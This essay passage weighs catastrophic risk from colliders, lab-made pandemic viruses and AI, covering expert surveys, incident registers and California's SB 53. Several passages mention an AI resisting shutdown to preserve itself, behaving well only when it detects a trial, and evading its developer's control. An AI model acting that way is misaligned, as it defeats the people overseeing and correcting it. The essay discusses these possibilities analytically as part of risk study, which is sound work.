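- If it did not evaporate, it probably could not shed its electric charge. Cosmic rays make charged black holes too, and the Earth would have stopped some of them and come to harm long ago.
- If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the Earth will exist, or else grow so quickly that they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

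A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in a head-on collision at the LHC could be slow enough to stay. White dwarfs and neutron stars matter here because they are dense enough to stop even a fast one. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". They clearly understood that such a large possible loss called for more than one argument for safety.

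### When the argument is likelier to fail than the world

Giddings and Mangano's paper gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40 in a talk at Oxford. No human argument is that reliable, since even a one in a trillion chance of a mistake in the physics would be more than 10^28 times larger.

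Ord and colleagues turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report can only estimate the chance of X if A is true. The full chance is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the possible flaw adds one in a million to the risk. The total is then about a thousand times the reported risk. For an accident that would kill eight billion people, expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000.

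A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if papers in all journals received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Dar's argument about strangelets took around 30 steps, and with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap in its safety case. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had left out the contribution of one kind of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

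The correction matters only when the reported risk is tiny and the stakes are enormous. An extra one in a million makes no difference if the reported risk is 10%, and it matters little if the possible loss is one house.

The result depends on the least certain quantity in the formula, the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

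Many physicists would probably find 0.15% absurdly high. When a safety argument fails, we are left with whatever we would have believed without it, because a mistake in the proof that a machine is harmless doesn't make the machine dangerous. Someone who would have put the chance of disaster at one in a billion before reading any safety report should add only 1 in 10^13 for the possible flaw. Ord and colleagues reason similarly when they deny that their formula forbids dropping a pencil. Nobody knows how a falling pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous. The collider is a harder case because physicists could describe possible mechanisms, even if they thought them very unlikely.

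Independent arguments help whichever side is right. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 1,000,000, as long as no single mistake could undermine both. Kent warns that this may not hold for RHIC, since the evidence from the Moon also relies on theoretical assumptions. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he suggested that some experts argue for safety and others act as devil's advocates. Ord and colleagues recommend much the same.

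### Two estimates of a laboratory pandemic

Biologists have had a similar dispute about altered viruses. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States both made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They hoped to learn what might make the natural virus spread among humans. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 39 flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days because of the public debate. They ended the pause a year later.

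In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby called for a halt to research intended to create new pandemic viruses. They began with records of workers who had accidentally infected themselves in BSL-3 laboratories, which operate at the second-highest level of containment, and allowed for the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes a summary of the results. Each laboratory would have a 0.01% to 0.1% chance a year of starting a pandemic that killed between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, which the summary gives as 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. (The lower total goes with the higher probability. Multiplying the two lowest figures gives 200.)

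Fouchier started from the same kind of records and concluded that his research would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe. The difference comes largely from his precautions. In *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* (2015), he explains that his staff handle animals in pairs, do experiments inside sealed cabinets, wear protective masks and receive a vaccine against H5N1. If each precaution stops most accidents independently of the others, the remaining risk quickly becomes very small.

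As with the *Challenger* launch, the two sides disagree about the likelihood of the loss, not its size. Even if a pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, Fouchier's figure implies only 0.04 expected deaths a year. His probability is more than three million times lower than the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's argument is flawed, and his critics' lowest estimate is right in that case, the formula from Ord and colleagues gives a risk of about one in ten million a year. Expected deaths at the highest toll then rise from 0.04 to 140 a year, almost all of them due to the chance that his argument is flawed.

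Laboratory records can't settle how likely a catastrophic escape is. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* says that American laboratories sent the Centers for Disease Control 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, but nobody died or infected anyone else. Fouchier considers these records the best recent guide to American laboratories, despite their limitations.

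In a 2015 reply, Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that the lack of accidental virus infections in the American records doesn't mean the rate is zero. If nobody has caught a virus in N laboratory-years, the true yearly rate could be as high as about 3/N. For example, at a yearly rate of 0.15%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no infections in 2,000 laboratory-years. (The Moon's survival sets a weak bound for the same reason.) They add that workers in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan have caught infections in high-containment laboratories, and that laboratories usually underreport such cases.

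The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated the chance of an accidental pandemic from all American research of this kind at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. That is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for a single laboratory, but far above Fouchier's. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories that were working on such bird flu viruses in 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 14 laboratories would together have between a 1.4% and a 13% chance of starting a pandemic within ten years.

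Neither side seems to have neglected severity. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the probability of a pandemic by its death toll, and Fouchier's elaborate precautions make sense only because an escape could be so bad. The worst pandemic they considered would leave more than 80% of humanity alive, so the harm would be global but not necessarily irreversible for civilisation.

### The American ban

American policy has moved towards the critics. Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued notices on carrying out the order that month and the next, which are listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces earlier rules with a ban on federal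 funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers work that could cause serious harm to society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), an essay for a group that campaigns against such work, Simon Wain-Hobson takes the ban to include experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

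Borderline projects can still receive money if an independent board finds that the ban does not cover them. The policy allows 90 days (until October 2026) to set up the board, 120 days (until November 2026) for agencies to issue guidance to research institutions, and 180 days (until January 2027) for the institutions to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the guidance and the reviews are in place. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and the government acknowledges that stopping it would take legislation. NIH is also consulting until 19 October on a draft policy that would extend its biosafety rules to all biological hazards (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

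The ban can apply to harm far smaller than a billion deaths. The policy's examples of serious harm include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in farming. A virus that overwhelmed hospitals for a season would qualify, as would one that killed a billion people. Officials therefore don't need to estimate a death toll, but they also have no formal reason to treat the deadlier virus as worse.

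The policy's treatment of unlikely outcomes is more worrying. It defines research as having "the potential" for an outcome only if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It doesn't lower this threshold for greater harms, as Price's rule would require. A reviewer could therefore follow the policy correctly and disregard a 1 in 10,000 chance of creating a virus that might kill a billion people, or 100,000 expected deaths.

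Other scientists think the ban is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a halt to research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease. The ban could lead to many deaths if the banned experiments would have produced a vaccine in time for a natural pandemic. A full comparison would also have to estimate that loss, and its probability is no easier to find in laboratory records than the probability of an escape.

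## Surveys of how the public and AI researchers rate catastrophic risk

Surveys about nuclear power are probably the best evidence against impact neglect. By the late 1970s, reactor accidents had killed very few Americans. Many people still rated nuclear power as riskier than cars or handguns, in large part because they could imagine one accident killing tens of thousands.

### Rating thirty hazards

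In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out which risks society accepts by looking at those it already takes. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as driving, as from those others impose on them. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein instead asked people to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Participants also rated each risk on scales such as whether people face it voluntarily and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. Psychologists call this the psychometric method.

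*Rating the Risks* (1979) compared three groups of lay people with a small group of professional risk assessors. Everyone ranked 30 items by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others relative to it, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item. Members of a business and community club ranked it eighth, and the risk assessors ranked it 20th.

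The assessors' scores closely followed the number of people each activity kills in a year, while the lay scores followed it only loosely. Lay people did not think nuclear power killed many people in an ordinary year. But when they estimated how much worse a disastrous year would be, almost 40% gave answers implying more than 10,000 deaths, and more than 25% gave answers implying at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year. The psychologists concluded that the potential for disaster explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's yearly deaths and its perceived risk. It explained much less about the other activities, because few of them can cause a disaster.

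These people clearly treated a reactor differently from an ordinary factory, but it is harder to say whether they gave a large accident too much weight. On the official figures, the worst accident had an expected loss of about 0.0017 deaths a year. Raising the toll to 100,000 at the same odds gives 0.05, still far fewer deaths than swimming causes. So anyone who ranked nuclear power first must have thought a disaster was much more likely than the official study estimated, or counted something besides expected deaths. The official toll also left out later deaths from cancer, so some of the lay estimates may have been less extreme than they look.

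### Dread and the unknown

Ratings on many of the scales were correlated. For example, people who thought a risk was voluntary usually also thought it was well understood and controllable. The psychologists therefore used factor analysis, which finds characteristics that rise and fall together and replaces them with a few underlying dimensions. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, calls the two main dimensions dread and the unknown. A dreaded risk is one that people find frightening, uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. An unknown risk is new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to take effect. People rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale, but they thought X-rays, which also involve radiation, were familiar and not very dreadful.

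Dread mattered most to the risk scores. The psychologists could predict the students' and League members' average scores for each hazard almost perfectly from the ratings of dread and lethality and people's estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. Individuals may have followed the pattern much less closely than the group averages did. Dread and catastrophic potential also tend to occur together, so the ratings alone can't show whether people fear nuclear power because an accident could be large, or imagine a large accident because they fear it.

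Later surveys in this tradition used longer lists of characteristics, including risk to future generations, which is the closest the research comes to measuring permanence. People tended to give high ratings on this scale to the hazards they also dreaded and thought catastrophic. That suggests they care about lasting harm, but because these characteristics occur together in the same technologies, the surveys can't separate the effect of permanence from that of size.

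### Small accidents as warnings

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued that no formula based only on the death toll could adequately measure an accident's seriousness. This included the many proposed formulas that, like the old Dutch line for industrial accidents, give extra weight to deaths that happen all at once. One reason was that accidents are also signals of trouble to come. People learn little about trains from a crash that kills dozens. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, but it made many people think that engineers did not understand their own reactors.

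Reacting strongly to an accident that harms nobody can be reasonable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new type of plant has a serious design flaw, and that a minor accident in its first year has a 50% chance of happening if the flaw exists and a 5% chance if it doesn't. If a minor accident happens, the chance of a flaw rises to about 9%. If the flaw would eventually kill 1,000 people, expected deaths rise from 10 to about 92. Someone who dismissed the accident because it did no damage would be making a mistake close to impact neglect, since they would be ignoring the much larger harm it makes it reasonable to expect.

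Whether people notice such a warning depends on who passes it on. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why events that experts consider minor often cause great public alarm. They argue that hazards interact with psychology, social groups and culture in ways that can strengthen or weaken the public response, so their framework allows for both overreaction and neglect. But it can fit almost any reaction after the fact, which makes it more useful for describing a scare than for predicting one.

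A disaster may also make people more frightened while reducing the harm they expect. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, compared two small surveys taken just before and just after the accident. People dreaded nuclear power more after Chernobyl and thought they knew more about it, but they rated its severity lower. Perhaps they had imagined something even worse. Researchers in this field also tend to define severity as the chance that a mishap will be fatal, and people may have learned from the news that most of those exposed survived. The samples were too small to be conclusive, but the results suggest that dread may be a poor measure of how much harm people expect.

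### When fear ignores the odds

People who dread a very unlikely accident may be making the opposite mistake from impact neglect. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people tend to disregard how unlikely it is. He cites public reactions to abandoned waste dumps, the pesticide Alar and anthrax.

Part of his evidence comes from experiments with electric shocks. In one by Rottenstreich and Hsee, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. If the amounts had been proportional to the chances, someone who would pay $7 to avoid the 1% chance would have paid $693 to avoid the 99% chance. Few people would pay that much, but they could have offered much less than $7 to avoid the 1% chance. Other researchers found that a vivid description of cancer had a similar effect. People who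 read one did not reliably offer more to remove arsenic from drinking water when the risk was ten times larger.

People can also misjudge the odds, which is a different error. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes of death occur, and found that they overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. Someone who thinks a meltdown is a thousand times likelier than it is may be weighing probability correctly but starting from a wrong estimate. Correct statistics should calm that person, but they would do little for someone who isn't thinking about probability at all.

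Probability neglect is compatible with neglect of size, because both could happen when people judge by feeling, as they seem to have done with Hsee and Rottenstreich's pictures of pandas. If someone's concern depends only on how frightening the image of a disaster is, changing the disaster's probability or size will make little difference. The table below lists three accidents that such a person might fear equally.

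| Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8 billion | 8,000 |

If this person's level of concern is right for the accident in the middle row, it is far too high for the one in the top row and far too low for the one in the bottom row. The same concern would look like hysteria to an observer who saw only the top row and like impact neglect to one who saw only the bottom row.

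### Which catastrophes are easy to imagine

This explanation implies that people will fear a catastrophe they can picture and may ignore one they can't. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests using this tendency deliberately. He says people are much more likely to protect themselves after being reminded of real cases where things went wrong, though he also warns of pointless precautions.

People have no real case of an irreversible accident to draw on, but the nuclear surveys show that they don't necessarily need one to imagine a catastrophe. Participants rated nuclear power before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, when they had no reactor catastrophe to remember, and many presumably took their image of one from Hiroshima. People may take their image of an AI catastrophe from films in the same way, although they know the films are fiction. They can easily picture losing a job. *Perception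 Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites an American survey in which most people worried more about concrete problems such as job losses than about existential risk.

That result could mean that people find extinction too abstract to worry about, or that they think losing a job is much more likely, which is a good reason to worry about it more. Researchers have to ask about likelihood and impact separately to tell these explanations apart.

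### How voters and researchers rate AI scenarios

For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios, from privacy problems and economic instability to terrorist weapons and the collapse of civilisation. The experts had all published at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences.

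Both groups rated the existential scenarios as much less likely than the others but more damaging. This result, like the survey that ranked car crashes last, is evidence against the crudest form of impact neglect. Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did, and the gap was about twice as large for impact.

The ratings are much weaker evidence of whether people give the largest harms enough weight. In the statistical model of Gruetzemacher and colleagues, existential scenarios scored about 1.5 lower than the rest on likelihood and about 1.0 higher on impact. If the two scales are comparable, an official who added the scores would rank the end of civilisation below economic instability. That ranking would make sense only if a step on one scale meant about the same as a step on the other, but a step in impact might mean ten times the harm or a million times, and nobody told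 the participants which. Engineers have the same problem with risk matrices.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also made "accident" and "existential" separate classes of risk, so the accident class excluded any accident that ended civilisation. Both groups rated accidents near the middle for likelihood and impact. Because these ratings cover only the remaining accidents, they do not confirm Rob Bensinger's worry that the word "accident" sounds minor.

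It is unclear which group is closer to the truth. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the experts may be complacent, perhaps because they have reason to play down risks they may be causing, or that voters may be alarmed by emotive subjects such as terrorism. Of the 8,000 researchers they emailed, only 120 (1.5%) agreed to take part, and those who did may not be typical.

Brauner and colleagues compared how 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rated 71 possible developments, including good ones such as AI creating many jobs and bad ones such as AI considering humans a threat. The experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more beneficial, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit when they judged a development's overall value. This is consistent with the other survey, in which voters gave the higher likelihoods, because that survey listed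 only harms. This one also included benefits, and experts who expect more of AI in general will give many of the items a higher chance.

Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 developments, so the average development had about 234 ratings from the public but only 25 from experts. The survey is therefore better at comparing the groups overall than at showing what experts think about any particular danger. Participants also gave each development a single rating for risk, so it is impossible to tell how much of that rating reflects severity.

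The experts' combination of high benefits and low risks is common. Brauner and colleagues note that people generally think useful technologies are safer, although a technology can easily be both useful and dangerous. Someone who likes working on AI may let that feeling influence both judgements, or may have good reasons for both. People who know more about AI don't consistently view it more favourably. Some studies that Brauner and colleagues cite found that people who know more about AI trust it more, while another found that those who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI was riskier.

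All of these ratings predate the AI incidents of summer 2026, but they would make a useful baseline. Researchers could put the same 18 scenarios to voters again to check whether the incidents changed how likely people think a catastrophe is, how bad they think it would be, or both. A general question about whether people are worried would not be enough, because dread and perceived severity moved in opposite directions after Chernobyl.

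### Whether someone can always turn it off

A researcher who expects to be able to stop a dangerous AI has good reason to treat its failures as ordinary accidents. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts about this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a major machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Among respondents, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

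The answers varied with how well the experts knew AI safety research. Field asked how familiar they were with certain ideas from it, including scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field infers that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His figures make this less certain. Only 23% of the experts, about 26 people, knew the term that well, so the 15% who agreed were roughly four people. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but safety researchers account for some of it. About eight of them took part, and their average answer was so close to "strongly disagree" that none of them can have agreed. If all eight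 were among the 26, about 22% of the remaining 18 or so agreed, which is closer to 41%.

Existing views about AI could also affect what people read, since someone who already worries about losing control of AI has more reason to read about scalable oversight than someone who thinks the off switch will work. To test whether reading changed people's minds, Field gave each participant one of four short texts at random. These included a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts had a clear effect, but only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect.

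The survey gives little sign that the sceptics underestimate how bad a catastrophe would be. While 43% of the experts thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable for someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but would be very serious. Many of the disagreements were about what future AI will be like. Some experts thought of it as a tool without goals of its own, and others as an agent that would try to preserve itself. A tool could still do a lot of damage, but it would not resist being switched off.

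### Whether there will be a second chance

Turning off an AI helps only if someone does it before the damage becomes permanent. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found disagreement on this point in *Why They Disagree*, their analysis of interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast, which often features AI researchers. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and label each premise as a fact, forecast, definition, causal claim or value. They then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones.

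One comparison is between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the chance of catastrophe at 99%. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how quickly it will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

LeCun expects a continuing contest in which every new threat produces a countermeasure. If someone builds an AI to manipulate people, for example, he expects those people to have AI assistants that block it, as spam filters block unwanted email. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so that nobody gains a decisive lead. Yampolskiy replies that people can recover from mistakes in computer security but not from an existential catastrophe. He compares permanent control of a superintelligent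 AI to a perpetual motion machine, because engineers would have to write extremely complex software with no bugs and keep it that way for a century or more.

A 1% yearly chance of an accident humanity could not recover from becomes a 63% chance over a century. Keeping the risk over the century to 1% would require a yearly chance of about 1 in 10,000. If people could recover, the same 1% a year would mean one accident a century on average, and probably fewer, because engineers would learn from each one. So LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on the chance of a failure next year and still reach very different conclusions about whether to go ahead if they disagreed about whether people could recover from it.

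Koçak and colleagues report that people who argue about existential risk generally disagree about causes and forecasts rather than values. This weighs against impact neglect as an explanation of the dispute, at least among people who discuss it for hours in public. But the podcast guests in the study often left their values unstated, so language models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises, compared with about 5% of the forecasts. Two guests who both say extinction is unacceptable may also differ greatly in how much they would give up to avoid a 1% chance of it, and that difference may never come up in an interview.

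### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that we should expect to recover from AI accidents. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and organisations had to change how they worked. They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, since companies and regulators there want evidence that a system is reliable before they depend on it.

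If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will encounter most failures while the stakes are still low. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would probably have misunderstood many simpler orders first, so nobody would have put it in charge of anything important. They also think there are many ways to control an AI besides giving it perfect values. Its owners can monitor it, audit it, restrict its access and install fail-safes, as they do with other machines. They recommend that governments build resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because this would create single points of failure.

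Narayanan and Kapoor's view isn't impact neglect, because they have a reason for thinking that an accident would stay limited, and evidence can support or undermine that reason. In terms of the earlier example about waiting, they believe developers can run trials that are small enough to stop but still informative.

Gradual deployment is much better at revealing common failures than rare ones. If an AI fails dangerously once in 1,000 uses, a trial of 10,000 uses will almost certainly reveal the problem. If it fails once in 10 million uses, the same trial has only a 0.1% chance of revealing it, but a billion later uses would produce about 100 failures. Society could absorb those if each one did limited damage, as it absorbs plane crashes. The argument for gradual deployment is weakest for an AI that behaves well in trials because it can tell they are trials, since a longer trial wouldn't help.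 The argument also assumes that companies act on small failures, which BP often did not do at Texas City.

Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point is probably that a technology that spreads over decades gives people many chances to react to accidents. An accident is much more likely to be irreversible if it can spread through the whole economy before anyone reacts. But this protection depends on organisations staying cautious. If they quickly hand over important decisions to AI because their competitors are doing so, the comparison with electricity is less reassuring.

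### Harm without one decisive accident

Most of this debate is about whether a single accident could be too large to recover from. One of Field's respondents thought this focus was wrong, and said the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was "that it stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms". The philosopher Kasirzadeh develops a similar idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024).

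Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI taking control, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. These disruptions might include misinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses. People usually classify such harms as social rather than existential risks, because each is local and society can recover from it. Kasirzadeh objects that this overlooks how the harms might combine.

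Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 100. Each year, disruptions reduce this limit by 5 and repairs raise it by 4. After 50 years the limit is down to 50, and a shock of 60, which the society would once have survived, destroys it. An investigator who examined each disruption separately could correctly classify every one as an ordinary accident, but would be wrong to assume that their combined effect must also be ordinary.

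If repairs raised the limit by 5 a year instead, the society would never weaken. The accumulative theory therefore depends on whether harm outpaces repair, and Kasirzadeh leaves it to others to work out where the critical thresholds lie. Without those thresholds, almost any harm could be a step towards collapse, so it is hard to know what would count as evidence against the theory. Many of the harms on her list are also deliberate, so such a collapse would be only partly an accident. Her view still gives people who fear extinction and people who worry about present-day harms a reason to want some of the same things. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she treats resilience as important, though they are more hopeful about achieving it.

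A survey that asks about one scenario at a time could easily miss this kind of concern. Someone who shares Kasirzadeh's view might rate economic instability, cyberattacks and misinformation as moderate harms and still expect them to be disastrous together. The survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues contains a hint of such thinking. Voters who thought misuse of AI was likely also tended to expect geopolitical trouble, and those who expected geopolitical trouble tended to expect catastrophe. The experts' ratings of these dangers were less closely linked. Perhaps the voters had a chain of events in mind, but the same pattern would appear if anxious people gave high ratings to everything.

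## How AI accidents are classified and answered

The AI Incident Database, a public register of cases in which AI has gone wrong, is a likely starting point for adding up the smaller harms that worry Kasirzadeh. The database's editors accept any alleged "harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). By 2025 they had recorded more than 1,000. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes these as "individual and local risks", a group that includes crashes of self-driving cars, biased hiring software and leaks of personal data.

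A leaked address and a fatal crash each count as one incident, so the total number of incidents is a poor guide to how much harm AI does. Suppose a database records 300 incidents in one year, each costing $10,000, and in the next year records 200 of the same kind plus one that costs $1 billion. The number of incidents falls by a third, while losses rise from $3 million to about $1 billion.

The AI Incident Database aims to make similar incidents less likely to recur, according to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. For that purpose, a minor failure can be as instructive as a fatal one, and the editors don't offer the database as a measure of harm. The other large register, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), starts from clusters of news articles about the same event. *A pragmatic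 classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that even a register that overcounts some incidents gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so many harms go unreported.

What counts as one incident isn't always clear. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask how to count harm that one model causes across many people or separate deployments. If hundreds of copies of a model take part in one attack, an editor could reasonably record one incident or hundreds.

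A register of small incidents also puts only a weak limit on the chance of a huge one. After 1,000 incidents without a global catastrophe, the chance that the next incident will be one could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the reasoning Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections. At 300 incidents a year, that would allow nearly one global catastrophe a year. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, but that belief must rest on evidence from outside the register. The calculation also assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, which is doubtful because the systems are becoming more capable.

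### Which schemes record reversibility

The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes. One from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, sorts incidents by the harm they caused. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, records what the system was for, how it worked and why it failed. Two schemes from MIT sort incidents by cause and by subject. As Sidhu and colleagues describe them, none of these schemes sorts incidents by whether the harm is repairable. No one has applied any of them to the whole database. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with the CSET classification.

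Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, propose adding a field for severity, which they define as the level of impact or seriousness. An editor could use it to separate a leaked address from a fatal crash, but a single rating would still mix the size of a loss with its permanence. CSET has proposed that reports to governments also cover "remediability", or how far the harm can be put right. Sidhu and colleagues object that a reporter may find this hard to judge at first, and suggest making it optional or leaving it for a later report. For instance, an engineer who has just discovered that data was stolen can't know how far it has spread.

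Researchers who study only the largest risks sometimes omit permanence too. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, mentions an earlier scheme that includes reversibility, but leaves it out of his own seven dimensions. These include whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from one AI or several, and whether it reaches outsiders. He probably left reversibility out on purpose, because his dimensions are meant to help people choose precautions and every risk he considers is catastrophic by definition. But permanence also affects which precautions make sense. A plan for restoring essential services helps only if the accident leaves people able to restore them. Grey and Segerie likewise argue that existential risks call for prevention.

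The word "catastrophic" is no help in telling these cases apart, because people use it for events of enormously different sizes.

| Source | What counts as catastrophic |
|---|---|
| California and New York laws | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Chin | Widespread harm, such as several million deaths |
| Grey and Segerie | Harm to about 10% of humanity, with recovery possible |

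Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, or 16 million times the number in the American laws. A legislator and a researcher could therefore agree that AI poses a catastrophic risk but expect very different things. Only Grey and Segerie separate catastrophes from existential risks by asking whether humanity could recover. Chin treats existential risk as a type of catastrophic risk, and the state laws don't use the term.

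### The fifty-person threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The figures in the table match the copy of the act in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*). The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on the scale given in the table, in a single incident where the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

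California's threshold of fifty matches the number of deaths in the British HSE's criterion for industrial accidents, though only HSE attached a frequency to it. The Texas City explosion, which killed 15 people and injured 180, would have met California's threshold if at least 36 of the injuries had been serious. So an AI accident about as large as a bad refinery explosion counts as catastrophic in California. The gradual collapse Kasirzadeh describes might not count, since the harm has to arise from a single incident.

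Developers don't have to wait for 50 casualties before they report something. They must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and there are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
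- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
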